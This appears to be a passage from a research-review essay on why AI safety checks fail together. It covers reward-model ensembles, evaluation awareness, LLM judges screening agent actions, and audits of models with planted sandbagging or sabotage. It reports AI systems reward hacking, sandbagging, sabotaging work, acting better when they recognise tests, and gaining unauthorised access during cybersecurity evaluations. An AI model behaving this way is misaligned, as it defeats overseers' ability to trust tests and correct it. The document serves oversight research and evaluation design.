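Researchers can measure how well a model writes code by running the code, but they can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do harm. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers instead stage scenarios, read signals from inside the model, and try techniques on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about real use, and experts can reasonably disagree.

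Training AI agents to do the research leaves the problem in place. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good new ones. If the tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn little about it. If agents propose their own measures, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that optimises it.

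### Goodhart's law as a selection effect

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Choosing whatever scores well is enough to cause this, even if nobody cheats.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate fixes for deception. Twenty of them work, 30 change only the behaviour that the tests measure, and 950 do nothing. Each test passes 95% of the first two groups and 5% of the third. Within each group, the tests' errors are independent of one another.

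| Tests passed | Real fixes left | Superficial fixes left | Useless fixes left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 950 | 2% |
| 1 | 19 | 28.5 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 18.1 | 27.1 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 3 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 0 | 40% |

Three tests remove nearly all the useless candidates. But adding more such tests cannot raise the share of real fixes above 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, because real and superficial fixes both produce the behaviour the tests measure. Seven more tests would only discard another five real fixes.

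Treating the passes as independent evidence here would greatly overstate the chance that a fix works. A fix that works is about 12 times as likely to pass one test as a fix that doesn't. Applying that ratio once for each of the three tests gives a fix that passes them all a 97% chance of working, when the true figure is 40%.

The ceiling depends on where the candidates come from. If a search process tries whatever raises the score, and superficial fixes are easier to find, they might outnumber real ones by nine to one, which would make the ceiling 10%.

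### How optimisation makes checks dependent

Training can make independent checks strongly correlated. Suppose a model has 1,000 kinds of unsafe behaviour, and two checks each miss 10% of them independently. Together the checks flag 990 and miss ten. The developer then trains the model until 99% of the flagged behaviours disappear. About 20 unsafe behaviours remain, and half of them are the ten that neither check detected.

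The model is now much safer, but the checks are much worse at finding the unsafe behaviours that remain. Each check misses 55% of them, and the share that both miss has risen from 1% to 50%. The correlation φ between their errors has risen from 0 to 0.82, although neither check has changed. A developer who relied on the miss rates from before training would expect the pair to catch 99% of the remaining problems.

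Training can also create new errors that tests with the same blind spot all miss. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model that learns to get high scores may improve its true quality, or it may learn to exploit the bias, which is called *reward hacking*.

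Averaging several judges helps only with the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a developer who generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are sufficiently rare and the judges have no constant bias on the question, the score of the chosen answer overstates its quality by an average of at most

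√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the judges' average error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, using five judges instead of one lowers this limit by 23%, and no number of judges can lower it by more than 29%. Searching through 1,000 answers instead of ten raises it by 73%. More searching can therefore outweigh the benefit of more judges.

Measuring how much judges disagree doesn't reveal an error they all share either. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be told apart from the scores alone, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality. Some training methods discard the answers on which judges disagree most. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that this could remove cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others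 miss.

### Early experiments with reward models

Reward models, which score answers during training, usually learn from people's preferences. In 2023, two groups tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. They varied only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In place of human judgement, they used a much larger reward model to label the training data and measure the true quality of the results.

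When the ensemble of five reward models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, true quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong. Optimising against one reward model eventually lowered true quality. Using the lowest of the five scores, or penalising disagreement between them, prevented this. In reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to train the language model itself, the method also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

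Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied more of the training process and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models, each with a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when two reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

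Ensembles of five reward models improved the results, and varying the pretraining helped most. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original language model's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when five models with the same pretraining did, and 90% when the five had different pretraining.

Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained language models' outputs had drifted far from the human preference data, and found five that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

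- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers people had preferred.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The reward models mostly agreed about answers like those in their training data. Training moved the language model towards more unusual answers, on which the reward models often disagreed, and combining their scores helped with those. But they overrated some kinds of unusual answer in the same way, so comparing their scores did not reveal the error. The evaluation had a similar weakness, because the larger reward model used to measure the results was trained on the same preference data. A separate judge that had not seen this data found more reward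 hacking.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the wrong labels were random, so the five reward models were unlikely to learn the same false rule from them. But human preferences can contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every reward model can learn such a bias, and training can exaggerate it.

### Later results on shared blind spots

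Later work explains why adding members to an ensemble stops helping. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that in an ensemble of n reward models, the effect of the members' independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As the ensemble grows, the result approaches that of a single reward model with only the shared bias, which is ideal if there is no shared bias.

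In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of models graded a language model's solutions to school math problems. Accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the panel's scores kept rising, because the language model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the panel accepted even when the answer was wrong.

Training a reward model on known exploits may not be enough to stop a language model from exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes adding about 15,000 examples of known exploits to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, and the language model could still exploit it.

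*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of an inherited blind spot. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught two small language models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". In one set-up, a strict judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions that were not used in training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. Training had not erased facts such as Rome being the capital of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

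A majority vote of five judges barely helped, rejecting ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The two language models then refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals. The judges came from different developers but doubted the same kind of answer. Training also exaggerated their doubt. With four different judges at the strict setting, Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't show the problem, because the models refused other kinds of question less often.

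Refusing to name Belgrade is harmless, and these were small models with very strict judges. Yue and Vance also tried a refusal task, but the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so it remains unclear whether blind spots spread the same way there. The trivia results do show that a few consistent errors in training can affect a whole category, and that adding judges with the same tendency doesn't prevent it.

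### When a model recognises a test

A model has *evaluation awareness* if it can tell that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, its awareness is what engineers call a common cause of failure, because it can make every behavioural test falsely reassuring, whoever designed or graded the test.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 45% chance of recognising a test, and always behaves well when it does. When it doesn't, each test has a 50% chance of catching it. If the model recognises each test independently, it has a 20% chance of passing five tests and a 0.2% chance of passing twenty. But the tests may share a cue, such as an implausible office or a familiar writing style, so that the model recognises all of them or none. Its chance of passing is then 47% for five tests and 45% for twenty.

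Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which it tested in scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected it to recognise the other tests too, even when it didn't say so, because they were variants of these three. Anthropic therefore declined to give the full results in the system card, the report developers publish with a new model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

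A test result can be informative even when the model recognises the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the task itself may make a model suspicious. If the same task occurs in real use, the model will probably be just as suspicious there, so the test can still predict its behaviour. The test is less informative if the suspicion comes from something that only tests contain.

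### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers can ask a model afterwards whether it was in a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs in its internal activity. These methods can give very different answers. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude:

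| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that awareness of being tested had fallen by about four fifths. The answers to direct questions suggest that the newer model was much better at recognising tests. But asking can make a model consider that it might be in a test, so neither figure shows how often it recognised one while doing the task.

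More frequent remarks about being tested don't necessarily mean more awareness. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that it considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic reported significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, than in earlier models. It described awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, as significant and "not always verbalized".

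Researchers also disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and a study of open models in which such changes had little or no effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) helps explain the conflict by showing that a model can represent a test internally without mentioning it or acting on it.

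A more direct approach is to suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and see how its behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. The same intervention increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 by more than it had in earlier models. This suggests that awareness of being tested was improving at least some of the test results.

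Methods that read a model's internal activity are hard to check because researchers rarely know whether the model truly recognised a particular test. To create cases where this was known, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They applied ten simple classifiers, 22 readings from a second method, and a model trained to describe another model's internal activity. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

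The symbol is also a proxy. In one set-up it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The model may have learned to mark questions that look like exams and ignore other signs of a test. Still, the internal methods failed even though the cues it used were fairly obvious.

### Choosing better proxies

In the example of the 1,000 fixes, adding a test of a different property can raise the share of passing fixes that work above the 40% ceiling. Suppose one of the original tests is followed by a test that passes 95% of real fixes but only 5% of both superficial and useless ones. About 83% of the fixes that pass both will work, compared with 38% for two tests of the original kind. If the new test instead passed half of the superficial and useless fixes, adding it to three of the original tests would still raise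 the share that work from 40% to 56%.

Varied tests also help when the tests are training targets. Anthropic's automated researchers found fixes that generalised only when Chen and colleagues scored the fixes on several benchmarks with different sources and framings.

A proxy that contains less knowledge can still be useful because of where its errors fall. Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a vote among 32 answers from the untrained language model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer counted as correct, and otherwise the model being trained earned a reward only for saying "I don't know". This method involved no judgment about former states, and the two models trained with it refused only 9% and 11% of the capitals they had known. In five of six tests, it did about as well overall as training with the true answers. In the sixth, the untrained model was often confidently wrong, so its vote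 rewarded too many false answers, which is a different blind spot from the judges'.

Developers can look for some blind spots before training begins. Yue and Vance suggest giving the judge answers that are very likely to be right and counting its rejections in each category of question, because a judge could accept most of these answers overall and still reject nearly all of them in one category. To test for safety, developers could similarly give a judge answers known to be unsafe and count how many it accepts in each category.

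Checking a proxy against an outside measure is harder when that measure is another model. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the outside measure looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent. But when Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as outside measures, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. The two models tended to rank answers to the open-ended questions in opposite orders, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on those questions.

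Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether a method helps non-experts reach the right conclusion on questions that they find hard to judge but experts can answer. This would validate the method on those questions, but using it on a more capable AI system would still require assuming that the two situations are similar enough.

Real events provide a check that doesn't depend on a chosen benchmark. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. Such incidents can correct a judgement based on proxies, but they come late, and developers can't safely wait for the most serious failures to happen.

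## How can dependence between checks be measured?

To measure how often checks fail together, an evaluator needs cases already known to be unsafe. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect unsafe cases that resemble those the checks will meet in real use.
2. Run every check on every case.
3. Record each check's verdict on each case.
4. Compare the joint miss rate with the product of the separate miss rates.
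5. Repeat the comparison among cases of similar difficulty.

Evaluators need to keep each check's individual verdicts because they can't reconstruct them from totals. *NumTrace* (2026), a paper on tracing the numbers that AI financial analysts report, points out that a single pass-or-fail label for even two checks hides which one failed.

Testers also have to run every check on exactly the same inputs. A tester who prepares fresh inputs for each safeguard learns only whether the same kinds of harmful behaviour can get past all of them, not whether the same inputs can. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, acknowledge that an earlier version of their work confused these two questions. They also found that measuring safeguards one at a time does not predict how the combined system behaves, because one safeguard can alter the input before it reaches the next. For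 their set of seven safeguards, the separate measurements implied that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

A second check can seem to add protection only because the pair raises more false alarms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. Of 344 harmful requests that the protected model sometimes answered, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When the single monitor was also set to flag 1.8%, it missed 116, so the second monitor added eight catches rather than 45. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent.

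### Separating difficulty from shared faults

Checks can miss the same cases simply because some cases are hard, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. To find out how much of the overlap difficulty explains, an evaluator can group the cases by difficulty and calculate how many joint misses to expect in each group if the checks were independent within that group.

Suppose two checks each miss 96 of 1,000 unsafe cases, and 50 of those misses are the same. Independence across the whole set predicts about nine joint misses. Within levels of difficulty, it predicts more:

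| Cases | Number | Misses by each check | Joint misses expected within the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 96 | 32.3 |

The whole set has 41 more joint misses than independence predicts, and difficulty accounts for 23 of them, or 57%. The other 18 might come from a shared model or dataset, or from differences in difficulty that two levels are too coarse to capture.

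When comparing two checks, evaluators can score a case's difficulty by the share of other checks that miss it. They have to exclude the pair from the score, since otherwise any case that both missed would look hard. The score still depends on which other checks are available. If those checks all use similar language models, a blind spot shared by the models will look like difficulty. If they work very differently from the pair, their misses may be a poor guide to which cases are hard for the pair.

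Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the difficulty of 100 harmful requests by running the same automated attack twice on a model with no safeguards. Successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, and none exceeded it by more than 0.026, which is within measurement error. A correlation of about 0.6 between two safeguards may therefore reflect only which requests the model is most willing to answer. Adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of the association among pairs that did not include a separate classifier model.

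### Rules and LLM judges for agent actions

The most detailed measurement for AI agents is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire published in October 2026. The paper covers checks that read each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. Yang used 1,119 actions from three test sets, of which 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions that should get a warning.

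One check was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The other four were LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat. On one test set, showing the descriptions to another judge, from DeepSeek, reduced its misses from seven to none. If every judge had seen them, the five checks together would have looked more reliable than they were.

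Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, the two judges mentioned earlier, each missed 10.5% of the unsafe actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%. If the rules and Claude Opus failed independently, both would miss the same 1.4% of the actions. They actually both missed 1.3%, or seven actions.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

*Multiplication-equivalent layers* is Yang's name for the effective number of filters introduced earlier. If n independent layers each miss a share g of cases, all of them miss a case with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and taking logarithms gives

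n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates. For two checks, that is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus are worth ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or 1.3 layers. The rules and Claude Opus are worth 2.06. A value above 2 means that the two checks missed the same action slightly less often than independent checks would.

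The lowest possible value of n can exceed 1, because checks cannot jointly miss more cases than the most accurate of them misses alone. This floor is ln(lowest miss rate)/ln(g). If one check misses 1% of cases and another misses 10%, including all the cases the first misses, the second check adds nothing, but n is still 1.33. Yang therefore reports each n with its floor, and also calculates where n lies between the floor and the actual number of checks, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence).

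Unlike the effective number of votes, Yang's measure uses the joint misses of the whole set, so it includes dependence that can't be seen in pairs of checks. But it doesn't measure accuracy. Two independent checks that each miss half of all cases have an n of 2 but still let a quarter of the cases through.

The results below count an action as missed unless a check blocked it outright.

| Combination | φ | n | Floor |
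|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| All four judges | | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and all four judges | | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The rules and any one judge jointly missed 7 to 14 of the 560 actions, fewer than the 19 that all four judges jointly missed. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang paired the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four on two test sets, the pairs were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

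Yang also repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. Individual miss rates changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

The contrast was weaker on 558 risky computer commands that another research team collected. Every check missed most of them. The rules paired with one judge scored about halfway between complete overlap and independence (0.43 to 0.49 on Yang's scale). Pairs of judges were still closer to complete overlap, at 0.11 to 0.19.

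### Cautions about the result

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they are independent. The test for independence used the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that one check misses a case when the other also misses it, divided by the odds that it misses a case when the other catches it. Independent checks have an odds ratio of 1. Yang decided in advance to accept independence only if a pair's 90% confidence interval lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. No pair met this standard. The closest had an interval of 0.36 to 1.35, and the other three had too few joint misses to pass even with an odds ratio of exactly 1.

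All four pairs met a looser standard, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30. But so did a pair of judges whose errors were clearly related, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had included the pairs of judges to test the standard, and therefore rejected it.

According to Yang, the data also cannot settle how much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty. When Yang used the other two judges to measure difficulty, the share was 54% or 62%, depending on how misses were counted. Adding the rules to the measure lowered these figures to 32% and 48%. Yang concludes that the rest of the overlap is not evidence of a shared fault.

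The rules had a low correlation with the judges but were inaccurate on unfamiliar cases. They missed about 6% of unsafe actions in two of the test sets, but their developers had used those sets to tune or correct them. On the third set, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 unsafe actions (52.9%). A fully independent check with that miss rate would still let through about half of what its partner misses.

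It is also hard to decide how to count an action that a check sends to a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 did this with 47 of the 560 unsafe actions, far more often than the other checks. Its miss rate is 1.4% if these count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. Yang found that counting them as caught reversed five conclusions, each time making GPT-5.5 look better. For example, it became the most accurate judge instead of an ordinary one, and the least correlated with the others. Under that count, it also caught 21 actions that the other three judges had all missed, though it had blocked only 13 of them. The right way to count depends on whether a human reviewer is available and would stop the action, and the study had no such reviewers.

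Evaluators also need to record which model gives each verdict. In 50 of 112 batches, Claude Opus 4.8 answered Yang's requests for Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those batches, only one field in the call records showed the substitution. It affected 79% of the unsafe actions in the cloud set but only 32% in another set, so comparing the test sets partly meant comparing the models.

Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the checks, so the measured rates may not hold against an attacker looking for actions that every check misses.

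### How many cases are enough?

Joint misses are rare when checks are accurate, so measuring them takes many cases. If the true joint miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no joint misses in N cases is (1−r)ᴺ, or about e⁻ʳᴺ when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when r × N is about 3. An evaluator who finds no joint misses in N cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N.

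In one of Yang's test sets, the rules and each judge had no joint misses among 129 unsafe actions, but the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The rules missed 6.2% of these actions. If a judge missed 5% independently of the rules, the expected joint miss rate would be 0.3%, and 129 cases are too few to distinguish that from a rate seven times as high. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% would take about 1,000 cases without a joint miss.

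An estimate of the joint miss rate is also imprecise when it rests on only a few joint misses. Two of the 560 actions (0.36%) got past the rules and all four judges, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

Detecting a strong correlation is easier than establishing independence. If two checks each miss 10% of 560 unsafe cases, the expected number of joint misses is about six if the checks are independent and about 26 if their correlation (φ) is 0.4. If each check misses only 1%, the expected numbers are 0.06 and 2.3, so even a strong correlation could easily go unnoticed. These calculations assume that the cases are unrelated, not rewordings of the same request.

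### Audits of models with planted flaws

Sometimes a check examines a whole model. Evaluators then need models with known flaws, but *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Researchers therefore deliberately train flaws into models and ask auditors to find them. They call these models *model organisms*, after the species that biologists study as stand-ins for others.

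In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which, code-named Cedar and Oak, sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

| Method | Cedar | Oak |
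|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures |
| Trying different prompts | Little improvement | 8-point improvement on the affected task |
| Probes for deception | High scores on many tasks | No usable signal |
| Training on one correct example | Large improvement | About 35 points, tested only after the game |

Reading transcripts and changing prompts both failed on Cedar, probably because both rely on the model's visible answers. The probes, which measure its internal activity, did detect something, but the auditors did not trust that result enough. After the first stage, they called Cedar the only model that should be deployed. On Oak, the first two methods raised some suspicion and the probes did not help.

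Several methods also raised false alarms on the same models. The first team had given two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these habits misled both the transcript readers and the probes. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Two sandbagging models are too few to estimate a joint miss rate, but the results show that methods that use different information can miss different flaws.

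Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested many more models. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Adding summaries of test conversations from the auditing tool Petri lowered this to 30.9%, but also changed which behaviours it found:

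| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

If runs on the same behaviour are independent, two runs with chat alone would both miss these behaviours 27% of the time on average. The figure is 15% for one run of each kind and about 15% for two runs with the summaries. For these two behaviours, a developer who had used only chat would gain from adding the summaries, but one who already used the summaries would gain little from adding chat.

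The method used to train the models affected how well almost every tool worked. The auditor's average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench contains no harmless models, so it doesn't show how often the tools would raise false alarms.

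A person and an AI system who audit a model together may not be independent checks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent generated and scored about 2,100 test conversations. A human reviewer then identified all five models correctly within two hours, while the agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one saboteur.

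The reviewer found most of the evidence by reading conversations that the agent had scored as especially concerning. The agent had usually flagged individual acts of sabotage correctly, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The reviewer corrected that error, but would probably have missed the sabotage too if the agent had never provoked it.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

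Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws can also be harder to find. A model trained directly to sandbag does not need to reason about it in writing, so reading its reasoning won't reveal the plan. But further training may remove this sandbagging more easily than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

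The training method can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models with planted quirks. The *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Crude training may therefore hide a flaw from some tools, although the correlations don't establish that the damage was the cause. One training method also left traces of the planted quirk in the models' internal activity, which could make the quirk unrealistically easy to find.

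Models with planted behaviours can also share an accidental fault. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the examples for one training method contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Models trained on these examples sometimes invented a user's next message, and a classifier found this in 20% of the audit transcripts it examined. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had not noticed the error, several tools might have appeared to detect hidden behaviour when they were all reacting to that error.

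If two methods both miss a planted flaw, that shows neither can be relied on to cover for the other on that kind of flaw. Success in catching a planted flaw is harder to generalise from. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of these models best approximate future systems.

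## How can shared assumptions in a safety case be found and counted?

Measuring dependence between checks directly requires many cases known to be unsafe. But a safety case usually concerns one new system, and nobody can run a staff survey or an expert review on a thousand examples of it. Developers and reviewers can still work out which pieces of evidence would fail together by tracing where each one came from and which assumptions it relies on.

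### Tracing the evidence

The work has five steps:

1. List every item of evidence that supports the main claim.
2. Record the provenance of each item: the models, data, people and methods that produced it.
3. List the assumptions each item needs.
4. Group the items that would fall together if one assumption were false.
5. Find the smallest sets of false assumptions that would leave no item standing.

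A provenance record should name who built a test as well as who ran it, and list the assumptions behind the result. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. A record of only the model, date and score would not have shown that the evaluations shared a partner, or that every result depended on that partner having blocked internet access.

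We can find the assumptions behind a piece of evidence by asking how an unsafe system could have produced the same result. A dishonest model might pass an honesty test because it recognised the test, or because the grader was easy to fool. Treating a pass as evidence of honesty therefore requires two assumptions: that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and that the grader recognises dishonesty.

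Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a way to write such assumptions down. Assurance 2.0, their method of building a safety case as a network of claims, separates what the evidence is from what it means. A *measured claim* might be that tests exercised a specified share of a program's code, and the corresponding *useful claim* might be that the program contains no unreachable code. The conditions for inferring the useful claim from the measured claim go into a *sideclaim*, and can include the accuracy of a model or the independence of two methods. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

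### An invented case with eight items

Suppose a developer's safety case uses eight items of evidence to argue that a new model does not secretly sabotage its work for the company's staff.

| Item | Provenance | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty test | The developer's questions, marked by an LLM judge | Same behaviour in tests; competent judge |
| Staged sabotage test | Scenarios by an earlier model, marked by the same judge | Same behaviour in tests; competent judge |
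| Long programming test | Public tasks, scored by a fixed program | Same behaviour in tests |
| Probe of model internals | A classifier run on transcripts of the three tests | Same behaviour in tests; realistic training examples |
| Red-team report | Contractors who attacked a test copy for two weeks | Same behaviour in tests; skilled attackers |
| Monitoring of visible reasoning | The same LLM judge, reading the model's reasoning in real work | Competent judge; no hidden aims |
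| Staff survey | 40 employees who use the model | No hidden aims; candid staff |
| Outside review | The developer's account of the other seven items | Full record; at least one other item sound |

"No hidden aims" is short for the assumption that the model can't hide its aims from those who watch it work. The other short names are mostly self-explanatory.

The probe depends on the behavioural tests, even though it reads the model's internal activity instead of its answers, because the developer ran it only on transcripts of those tests. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well, there may have been no sabotage for the probe to find.

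An item fails if any of its assumptions is false, so a set of false assumptions must include at least one from each of the first seven items to defeat them all. The programming test depends on only one assumption, that the model behaves the same in tests, so every such set must include it. If that assumption is false, the first five items fail. The other two, the monitoring and the survey, both depend on the assumption that the model can't hide its aims. Two false assumptions are therefore enough to defeat the whole case.

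In the only other defeating set from which nothing can be removed, the model behaves differently in tests, the judge is incompetent and the staff are not candid. Reliability engineers call such sets *minimal cut sets*, and use them to find the smallest combinations of faults that can make a plant or an aircraft fail.

The outside review doesn't make either set larger. The reviewers did not observe the model themselves, so their review has no support when the other seven items fail. It can still expose flaws in the developer's reasoning. A fourth behavioural test would not make the sets larger either, because it would need the same assumption as the other three.

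Some evidence is weak even when its assumptions hold, but the table counts each item as either sound or worthless. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) gives several reasons why a staff survey may provide little evidence, including its sample size, the framing of its questions and how well calibrated its respondents are.

The size of the smallest defeating set also depends on how finely the analyst divides the assumptions. If the first five items each had a separate assumption that the model behaved normally in that test, the smallest defeating set would grow from two assumptions to five, although the evidence would be the same. The analyst can avoid this by grouping two assumptions together if learning that one was false would cast doubt on the other.

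The method also misses any assumption that nobody thinks to list. In the example by Bowkis and colleagues, all ten papers relied on one theory about what training does to a model. A team that took this theory for granted might leave it out of the table.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

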